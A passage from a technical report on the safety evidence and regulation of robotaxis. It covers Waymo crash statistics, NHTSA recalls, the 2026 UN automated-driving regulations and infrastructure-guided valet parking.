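Less serious crashes are much more common, so their rates can be compared sooner. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives its results up to June 2026. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

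| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury when one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive, since dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor collisions to NHTSA, while about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police, according to a federal estimate. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no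 such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so human drivers probably look slightly safer in those rows than they are.

Teoh and colleagues accounted for under-reporting by removing robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. They began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, many of them duplicates, and identified 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation in control. They then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous brand. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They judged 22% of the crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable.

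Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). There were 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. There were no deaths, but human drivers would have been in only 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and would have had a one-in-three chance of being in none.

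In both comparisons, Waymo crashes much less often than human drivers, but the San Francisco results differ widely. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there and 76% fewer injury crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Most of the gap comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison and 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues'. The correction for under-reporting explains less than a third of that fivefold difference. The rest is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, where crashes are more frequent. Waymo's adjustment suits its own routes better, but makes the result depend on a model of local risk. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 3% higher than for human drivers,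 based on only two crashes.

Both studies compare Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. This is the right benchmark for asking whether replacing typical human driving with Waymo's would reduce crashes, but it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober and attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that included a stricter benchmark, human drivers in recent car models. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these drivers and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

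Another objection is that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the study were empty when they crashed, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty seats therefore probably explain only a small part of the result. A more basic limit is that both studies use mileage figures from Waymo and crash reports that companies wrote themselves. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description and all of a few.

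### Failures that crash rates leave out

If a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, the trip still counts as miles driven without a crash. Information about such failures comes mainly from recalls. A company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. Since Waymo owns its whole fleet, its recalls usually consist of a software update. In the four Waymo recall reports discussed below that were filed between May 2025 and July 2026, the field for the cause of the defect is blank or marked as not reported, so outsiders have to work out from the description of the defect whether perception or planning failed.

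On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Perception had worked, but planning chose the wrong response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report, so it narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

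Waymo's school bus failures began with a software release in August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is withdrawn. Waymo's software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had worked for some time without causing this problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after the release the cars sometimes stopped for a bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while children might still be crossing.

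Waymo found the cause in October 2025 and installed a fix in all affected cars by 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over waiting for the bus. The behaviour led to twelve traffic citations and no injuries. The Straits Times reported that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. Most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating came after the fix, so either the update did not fully work or the cars had other faults with the same result.

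According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through at speed because they failed to recognise the zones, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

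The problem came back in the autumn. From 1 October to 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November. None of the eleven cases caused a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide. The resulting recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

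A second recall of the same fleet, filed on the same day, concerns how the software handles a police officer's instructions when the officer is hidden from view. In May 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for an officer directing traffic at a junction, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off without a signal from the officer and collided with a vehicle that had been out of view. Tiền Phong reports Waymo's explanation that the software did not keep the officer's instruction in force while the officer was hidden. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November.

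In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars' collisions with objects such as gates and chains. The investigation also covers driving that may have broken traffic laws, according to the agency's *PE24016 Open Resume*. In the report for an older recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes sixteen collisions with such objects to how the system detected them or responded to them, a description that could refer to perception or planning. Waymo had installed the improved software in every car by the end of December 2024, more than four months before it decided to hold the recall, so the recall gave the public information about a fix already in place.

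Emergency scenes are the most serious gap in the crash figures, because blocking an ambulance can lead to a death without any collision. In a letter to all developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. NHTSA named no company and gave no numbers, so the letter can't be used to compare how often this happens with Waymo's vehicles, other developers' vehicles and human drivers. The agency called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

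### How the United States oversees robotaxis

American law does not require a regulator to approve a car before sale, unlike the 2026 United Nations regulations on automated driving. Each maker certifies that its own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall if it finds a violation or a safety defect. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, has called the framework elegant and effective, according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. None of the existing standards tests how well an ADS drives. Many assume a human driver; the brake rules, for example, specify how hard a foot must press the pedal. A company whose vehicle has no pedals or steering wheel may need an exemption from some standards. In July 2026 NHTSA granted one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

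Crash reports are NHTSA's main source of information about vehicles already on the road. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. A 2025 amendment raised the threshold for minor damage to roughly the level at which human drivers must call the police, which should make comparisons with human drivers easier. The order still does not require companies to report how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes at Cruise, a former competitor, that people might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

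The reports also depend on companies to describe crashes accurately and fully. Cruise ended its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later settled with the company over its failure to report that crash fully.

States decide who may operate robotaxis on their roads, and California can respond faster than federal rulemaking. Since 1 July 2026, its police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* describes other new rules for failures that crash statistics don't cover. Emergency officials can order companies to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes. Manufacturers must report system failures, cars that get stuck, and hard braking. The state can also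 limit a company's fleet size, speeds, locations or driving in bad weather without suspending its whole permit, and it placed this kind of limit on Waymo in November.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced work meant to lead to its first performance standards for automated driving. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International that will gather data for the standards. NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017, covering emergency responders, safety management systems, remote assistance and what a vehicle does after a crash. The federal government's regulatory agenda lists an early request for comments on "ADS Performance Assessments", according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable.

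Morrison told Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. American law requires this objectivity, but it limits what the tests can cover. A test could easily reproduce the hidden police officer now that the failure is known, but it is much harder to write a fixed test for situations nobody has thought of. Developers can also tune their software to any published list. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that the standards should therefore also test whether a vehicle recognises when it is in a situation it can't handle, takes a safe default action, and lets authorised people intervene.

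The balance between federal and state powers may also change. In a letter quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, and for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Depending on its terms, the programme could prevent a state from responding as California did when Waymo's recall remedy failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

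### Software updates and new inputs

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software and from cars with two generations of its driving system. Waymo combines them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part for a reliable comparison. A version that is on the road for only a few months can't collect enough miles to support conclusions about deaths. At 5 million miles a week, a single version would take about 27 weeks to drive the 136 million miles needed even if it had no fatal crashes. The version that caused the school bus failures was in general use for only about two months before Waymo began replacing it.

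Injury crashes are frequent enough to check much sooner. At its average rate, Waymo would have three or four in a week of 5 million miles. If an update doubled the rate, the change would probably be visible within a month or two. But this evidence is available only after the new software is carrying passengers. Before release, the developer can rely on miles driven by earlier versions only if it can show that the new version is at least as good in every way that matters. The school bus failures show how difficult this is, because a change to prediction made an existing feature behave dangerously.

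Waymo responds that past miles are evidence about its release process. It assesses each new version against its own acceptance criteria before release and uses the crash record to check that these assessments can be trusted. The record gives this argument some support. A 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd found that the Google project that became Waymo had a crash rate 64% lower than human drivers', close to the 2026 figure of 68%, although the software had changed many times in between. But Waymo used the same process to approve the August 2025 update, and later a freeway remedy after which cars again entered closed lanes. The evidence for the process is therefore much stronger for crashes in general than for the rarer situations that led to recalls.

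Regulators also have to deal with changing technology. When NHTSA revised how it handles exemptions, it explained that most automated driving operations change as the technology matures, so fixed conditions do not suit a vehicle for its whole life.

Waymo's past miles also provide no evidence about errors in a new kind of input. Some of its remedies already depend on information that the car's own sensors may not supply, such as flood risk and the locations of planned construction. If that information is missing or out of date, a car may drive into the hazard it was meant to avoid. V2X data would increase this dependence on outside information. In the collision at the junction, a roadside camera or another car might have kept the police officer in view and signalled the Waymo car to keep waiting. But Waymo's crash record cannot be used to estimate how often such a message would be late, wrong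 or missing, or to predict how the car would drive if its planner began to move off sooner because a partner had reported the junction clear. Waymo would have to restart its mileage count for every decision that depends on the partner's data.

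## The 2026 United Nations regulations on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two texts that would require makers of driverless vehicles to write a safety case, let a public authority examine it, and keep reporting on how the vehicles perform. SMIRK's safety case and Waymo's published mileage are both voluntary.

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but its members include the United States, China and Japan. It adopted two texts because countries regulate vehicles in two ways. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it, and UN Regulation 185 is for countries that require such approval. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) suits that system as well. Both texts contain the same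 technical requirements and cover cars, buses and goods vehicles.

### Legal effect

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. As of early December 2026, it is not yet in force. Members have six months to object from 30 July, the date of the legal notice (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would take effect in about a month. The regulation will not bind a country that objects, or one that gives notice that it won't apply the rules from that date.

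Each country still issues its own approvals, so the UN regulation does not give driverless vehicles automatic access to the road (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Britain, for example, plans two steps. An authority will check the vehicle against the UN regulation, and the government will then decide under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 whether it can drive safely and legally by itself on British roads. The transport secretary must also assess the performance of the whole self-driving fleet every year.

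GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty and has weaker legal force. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that collects the forum's papers, lists twelve members that voted for it, including the United States, China and the European Union. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), members are then expected to begin adding all or part of the text to their own rules, or explain in writing if they cannot. They may set stricter rules.

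The United States almost certainly will not copy the text into its regulations, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GTR 26 may still influence the voluntary guidance that NHTSA is updating. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, and NHTSA is taking comments on it until 31 July 2027. Canada will probably update its own standards in the coming years, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

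The forum also amended about 90 older UN regulations so that they make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### The test for acceptable risk

The regulations set two general conditions. An ADS must be free from unreasonable risk, and its safety must be "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver" (Regulation 185, quoted in the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

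Sidley's summary of the draft includes three more specific rules, none of which sets a numerical threshold. The system's driving must not cause a collision, the system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and it must try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the average one in Waymo's crash comparisons, and harder to check against statistics, because nobody can calculate the crash rate of careful drivers alone. Suppose that it is half the overall rate on Waymo's city streets, or 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The distance that a fleet with no fatal crashes needs then doubles from 136 million miles:

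3.0 / 1.1 × 100 million = 273 million miles

A maker seeking its first approval will usually have driven far less than that, so it has to rely mainly on tests and argument.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed passage in the draft guidance on the regulations would have manufacturers explain how they interpret and apply "competent and careful", without presuming any approach better than another. A manufacturer could compare its vehicle with a model of a reference driver, or check whether the vehicle shows the behaviour expected of a careful driver.

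These two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same event. In the Santa Monica crash, the Waymo car did better than the company's reference driver, a model of an attentive human who started at the same speed. A behavioural check would also test whether a careful driver would have chosen that speed outside a school at drop-off time, and the car might fail it. The proposed guidance would allow a manufacturer to use both approaches but would not require it to.

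The British government has considered stricter and looser alternatives. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. When an earlier government proposed the first, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics thought it too low for machines that never get tired. The Department for Transport still proposes to keep it, because nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured, and a stricter British rule would add to the international one and delay the safety benefits. But nobody has agreed on how to measure "competent and careful" either, which weakens the first reason.

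### What a maker has to supply

Much of the evidence is about the company rather than the vehicle. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to find, control and review safety risks, from development until after the vehicles are on the road. Internal and external auditors review the system periodically. The draft guidance covers topics such as a written safety policy, training plans, and the qualifications of people who make decisions that affect safety. Waymo's school bus failures began with a release that had passed the company's own checks, which shows why regulators examine processes.

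The manufacturer must then test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times, but the people in it follow scripts. A track test uses the vehicle's real brakes and sensors, but covers only a few staged scenes. Tests on public roads involve real people, but dangerous moments are rare.

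Because so much depends on simulation, the maker must show that the simulation is credible. It must understand the simulator's limitations well enough that others can tell which results to rely on. For example, it could compare the stopping distances for the same emergency stop on a track and in the simulator. SMIRK would have difficulty meeting this requirement because it has run only in a simulator.

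The safety case brings this evidence together. The maker describes the system and its ODD, including the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, then sets out claims, arguments and evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. For example, the maker might claim that the vehicle can avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, argue that it slows down wherever its view is blocked, and support this with track and simulator results at different speeds and distances. The case must cover ordinary driving, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's parts, and someone independent must review it.

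After approval or release, the maker must monitor its vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle must also carry a data recorder so that investigators can see what the system did.

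The European Commission wants this monitoring to cover warning signs as well as crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises research that the Commission presented in October 2026, which used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers tested how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. These measurements could show that a fleet is becoming less safe before anyone is hurt. But neither would detect a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus when nobody is in front of the robotaxi.

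### How an authority checks a safety case it did not write

Under Regulation 185, the approval authority or its appointed technical service audits the safety management system, assesses whether the maker's test environments are suitable, and then examines the safety case. If it has doubts, it can demand further evidence or run its own confirmatory tests on a track or on the road.

If a manufacturer submitted a driverless car that used SMIRK's pedestrian detector, the auditor could ask why the company considered recognising 93% of pedestrians enough. Citing a worked example in a guidance document would be a poor answer. An assessor of the test environment could ask whether eight computer-generated figures are enough to represent the public. The examiner of the safety case could check the claim about recognising pedestrians against the results and find that the complete system missed the construction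 worker far more often than the woman in business clothes. The authority could then test on a track whether the car stopped for a dummy in work clothes.

The last two steps are possible only because SMIRK's developers published results for each figure. A maker that reported only the overall miss rate could satisfy an inattentive examiner. An authority's own tests are the best protection against this because the maker doesn't choose them, but the regulations let each country decide whether to run any.

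The checking procedure also has gaps. In October 2026 Britain told the working group that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It asked whether to align, simplify or even remove the assessment section. Official guidance should help, but the forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance will add no new obligations, and if Regulation 185 takes effect in January, the first applications may arrive before the guidance is final.

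Mutual recognition makes a thorough first check more important. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's rules on the competence of approval authorities apply to countries that receive an approval granted elsewhere, and Britain replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A vehicle's safety in several countries could therefore depend on how well one authority understood the safety case. The working group has listed a review of the mutual recognition provisions as a future topic.

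### Objections from consumer advocates and carmakers

In January 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft of GTR 26. Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of driverless vehicles, replied on 23 February. Both said a major weakness of the draft is that it gives no objective way to measure whether a vehicle drives as well as a competent and careful human.

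Consumer Reports calls the comparison a sound general concept but not enough by itself. It wants criteria that makers can use to certify their vehicles and NHTSA can use to check them. In its survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. The UN regulations contain nothing like a pass mark for perception. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the regulations rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests.

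The carmakers propose dropping the comparison with a human driver until researchers can measure it, and relying meanwhile on the condition that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. Neither condition has a number attached. Consumer Reports points out that in American law NHTSA mostly decides what counts as unreasonable risk when it investigates a defect, after the vehicles are in use. The draft guidance would partly address both critics' concerns by making each maker explain its method, but it would not make different makers' results comparable.

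The two organisations disagree most about outside review. Consumer Reports warns that if NHTSA adopted safety cases without independent checks, they could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the maker alone deciding whether its vehicle is safe enough. It would accept either an evaluation directed by NHTSA or verification by independent experts. The carmakers reply that American law has no approval before release and that NHTSA lacks the powers and staff for it. They say that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and provides no way to appeal. They prefer document audits and enforcement after release, and would let reviewers work for the maker if they are organisationally separate from the developers.

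Their point about capacity is serious, but nobody can test it until authorities start handling applications under Regulation 185. It supports building up the authorities' expertise as much as abandoning their review. The American record also gives some support to Consumer Reports, since Waymo's own checks passed software that later led to recalls, and Cruise did not fully report a serious crash. An outside reviewer might also have missed the software faults, but would have had no commercial interest in the release date.

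The carmakers also object to the rule that the system's driving must not cause collisions. They call it unachievable because sensors can be obscured, other road users are unpredictable, and vehicles need distance to stop. The objection is only partly convincing, because a stationary robotaxi does not cause the collision when a speeding driver hits it. But if a vehicle hits a cyclist because its learned detector missed them, it breaks the rule, and no maker can promise that this will never happen. Read literally, the rule is stricter than the general condition, which allows some remaining risk.

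The carmakers also object that their safety cases could be used as admissions in American courts. Lawyers for crash victims can demand a company's internal documents, and a safety case records every hazard the company knew about and why it accepted the remaining risk. The carmakers want protection against this use. Without it, companies might write more guarded safety cases, which would be less useful to an examiner.

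Despite all this, the carmakers supported adoption. They want one set of rules across markets, and GTR 26 is a step towards that.

### China's more detailed standard

China's mandatory national standard takes a different approach to the vagueness that both critics complained about. A Chinese delegate said in January 2026 that the standard builds on the draft of GTR 26 and adds provisions and more detail to fit the country's regulatory system, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China also helped lead the drafting of the UN texts and told the forum in June that it was willing to implement them.

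Under the general UN text, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and a maker cannot be sure in advance how much evidence is enough. The carmakers complained that a duty to cover all "reasonably foreseeable" situations, with no set number of scenarios, creates an infinite number of tests. Detailed provisions give a clearer answer, but developers can tune their software to them, as they could to NHTSA's planned performance standards.

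A common text is also less useful when countries add their own requirements. If China's requirements are stricter or more specific, a manufacturer with European approval will still need further evidence for the Chinese market.

### Work left for the second phase

The working group that drafted the regulations has a mandate for three more years. It plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its first meeting in that period is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague.

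In October 2026, Japan proposed that the group identify the problems raised by end-to-end systems, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then amend the regulations if necessary. Japan recognises their advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that the model's behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident.

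The existing rules do not prescribe any technology, so they already apply to end-to-end systems, but meeting them is difficult. A maker with a modular system can use its detector's miss rate to support a claim about pedestrians. An end-to-end system may have no separate detector to measure, so the maker has to rely more on tests of the whole vehicle. Makers must also investigate safety-related events and learn from them, which is harder when nobody can find the cause.

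Britain has examined whether an authority could approve an ADS as a separate technical unit. Authorities already approve tyres, lights and glazing this way, with responsibility divided between the supplier and the vehicle maker. With separate approval, a company that supplies the same ADS to several carmakers would not need the whole assessment repeated for every vehicle type.

An ADS is much harder to separate from its vehicle than a tyre. Stopping distance depends on the system's reaction time and the vehicle's brakes, and the sensors' view depends on where the carmaker mounts them. Britain's paper lists three problems: the requirements are difficult to split, one company may withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility may be unclear. It suggests that the companies share safety management requirements and test the ADS in real vehicles.

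Several smaller gaps concern vehicles in which the ADS can hand control back to a person. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed clarifications in October 2026. One would stop the system from handing over control at the user's request without first checking that the user is able to drive. Another would require the system to keep safe control until the handover is complete.

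The list also covers software updates, including how large a change must be before the rules on updates apply. Waymo's school bus failures suggest that the size of a change is a poor guide. The European Commission has also proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet at once.

### Data from outside the vehicle

In May 2026 the working group listed connectivity and remote assistance among the items that the first versions of the regulations do not address (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), although connectivity had come up during the drafting. In October 2025 the international associations of carmakers and suppliers proposed wording for an annex on "information from other sources". In December Germany proposed clarifying the "management of signals from other systems", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* (2025).

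The regulations neither require nor rule out any particular technology, so a manufacturer may use V2X messages, but the general conditions still apply. If a vehicle drives faster past a parked van because a roadside unit reports that nobody is behind it, the safety case has to show that the risk remains acceptable when the unit misses someone.

A proposed change to the guidance would similarly make the ADS always responsible for both detecting and responding to instructions from police officers and others who direct traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. It would also remove two examples involving remote intervention. Under this wording, the Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer would have been responsible for waiting, whether or not a roadside camera could have helped it.

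The maker would find it difficult to collect evidence about the roadside unit. The 1958 treaty covers vehicles and the equipment and parts that can be fitted to or used on them, so an authority could hardly approve a pole-mounted sensor under it, even if Britain's idea of approving an ADS separately succeeds. The regulations require makers to manage safety requirements through their supply chain, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that carmakers often have a limited view of their suppliers' own suppliers. A city that owns a roadside unit may have no contract with the carmaker, and so no obligation to show its records to an auditor or announce a software change.

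Britain's work on remote support may provide a starting point. It includes a suggested requirement for how an ADS must perform when it expects help from a remote operator and does not get it. The same requirement could apply to a vehicle that expects a message from a partner. It would cover messages that never arrive but not wrong ones, because a wrong message gives the vehicle no such sign of a problem.

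## Driverless parking guided by sensors in the building

European Union law already covers one kind of driverless vehicle that acts on data from sensors outside the vehicle, although the 2026 United Nations regulations do not yet address connectivity. In automated valet parking, the driver gets out at a drop-off area, and the car drives itself to a space and returns when called. The parts supplier Bosch and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz developed such a system for the P6 parking garage at Stuttgart airport, where sensors in the building detect obstacles.

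### A trip through the Stuttgart garage

Bosch's *World first*, the announcement of the system's approval, describes how a trip works. The driver books a space in an app and leaves the car in the drop-off area. Once everyone has got out, the parking system checks that the route to the space is clear and that its other technical conditions are met. The app then notifies the driver that the parking system has taken control. Bosch's sensors monitor the car's lane and the area around it, and the car converts the information into driving manoeuvres, including on the ramps between floors. If the sensors detect an obstacle, the car stops and continues only when the route is clear.

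Bosch did not name the type of sensor or say whether the car's own sensors check for obstacles. *Driverless parking system approved for commercial use in Germany* (Moran, 2022) includes a photograph of a Bosch stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing images from two lenses, so the building probably uses cameras.

Bosch announced on 30 November 2022 that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) had approved the system. Reuters' *Bosch, Mercedes-Benz to roll out fully-automated parking at Stuttgart Airport* (2022) noted that the approval covered only the airport garage. The approval is based on a 2021 German law that permits driving at SAE level 4 and a 2022 ordinance with detailed criteria. It lets customers use their own cars, whereas a 2019 special permit for the Mercedes-Benz Museum garage in Stuttgart covered only development vehicles. At launch, the eligible cars were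 certain S-Class and EQS models built since July 2022. A Greek news report, Dnews' *Αυτόνομη στάθμευση*, describes the service as already running.

### What the building sends and what the car checks

The international standard for such systems, ISO 23374-1, came out in July 2023, after the Stuttgart approval. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2023) describes a system whose parts are spread across the car, the building and the user, and often come from different organisations. The standard allows three ways of dividing the driving between car and building. The Stuttgart system matches Type 2, in which the building does most of the driving. According to SAE's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026), the building in a Type 2 system assigns the destination, plans the route, detects objects and decides how to respond, locates the car, and calculates its path and speed. The car supplies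 the steering, brakes and motor.

Bosch's announcement does not describe its messages, but ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Automated Vehicle Marshalling (AVM)* (2024), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, defines messages for Type 2 systems in general. The building can send a series of waypoints, each with a position, heading, speed and curvature, which the car follows using its own control software. It also sends the clear distance along that path. It can instead send direct commands for curvature and for speed or acceleration. Either way, it can request an emergency stop.

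*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) reports that a system in four BMW factories sends 150-byte messages ten times a second. That is half the average data rate of the object lists in late fusion. The car does not need a list of pedestrians, because the building has already planned around the ones it detected. The car therefore depends on the building even more than a car using late fusion depends on its partner.

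The car can still check the messages themselves. In ETSI's format, each message carries its length, an identifier, a counter and a checksum, which can reveal lost, repeated or corrupted data. A separate driving permission limits speed and curvature and expires at a stated time, so the clocks in the car and the building must agree. *Automated Valet Parking Technology Assessment and Use Case Implementation Description* (2025), from 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecommunications companies, includes a separate time synchronisation for safety and requires the car and the building to authenticate each other before any trip starts.

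If the building's detector missed a toddler between two parked cars, none of these checks would reveal the error. The message would be intact, recent and genuine, even though the path it contained led to the child.

### When the radio link drops

Bosch's announcement does not describe what happens if the car loses its link to the building. Under ETSI's scheme, a car that receives no new driving permission can stop when the last one expires, so how long each permission lasts determines how far the car drives without guidance. At 30 km/h, the car travels 8.3 metres for each second without a new permission, then needs about 5 metres to brake.

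Pandey and colleagues analysed a depot where the building guides delivery vans at up to 15 mph. They set a limit of 3 seconds on how long a van may keep driving after the link fails, reasoning that it travels 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its own radar and camera. But 15 mph is 6.7 metres per second, so the van travels 20 metres. Braking takes about 3 metres, so the limit should be about 1 second if the van has to stop within 10 metres of where the link failed. The error matters less for these vans than for a car that depends entirely on the building, because the vans' own sensors keep working and can trigger the brakes.

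Pandey and colleagues also rated the depot's hazards under ISO 26262. All eight hazards they identified end in a collision with a pedestrian. The table gives the integrity level they assigned to each safety goal, from QM (the lowest) to C.

| Safety goal | Responsible | Under 10 mph, access restricted | 10–25 mph, access restricted | 10–25 mph, people walk freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles independently | Van | QM | QM | B |
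| Brakes work despite a single failure | Van | QM | QM | B |
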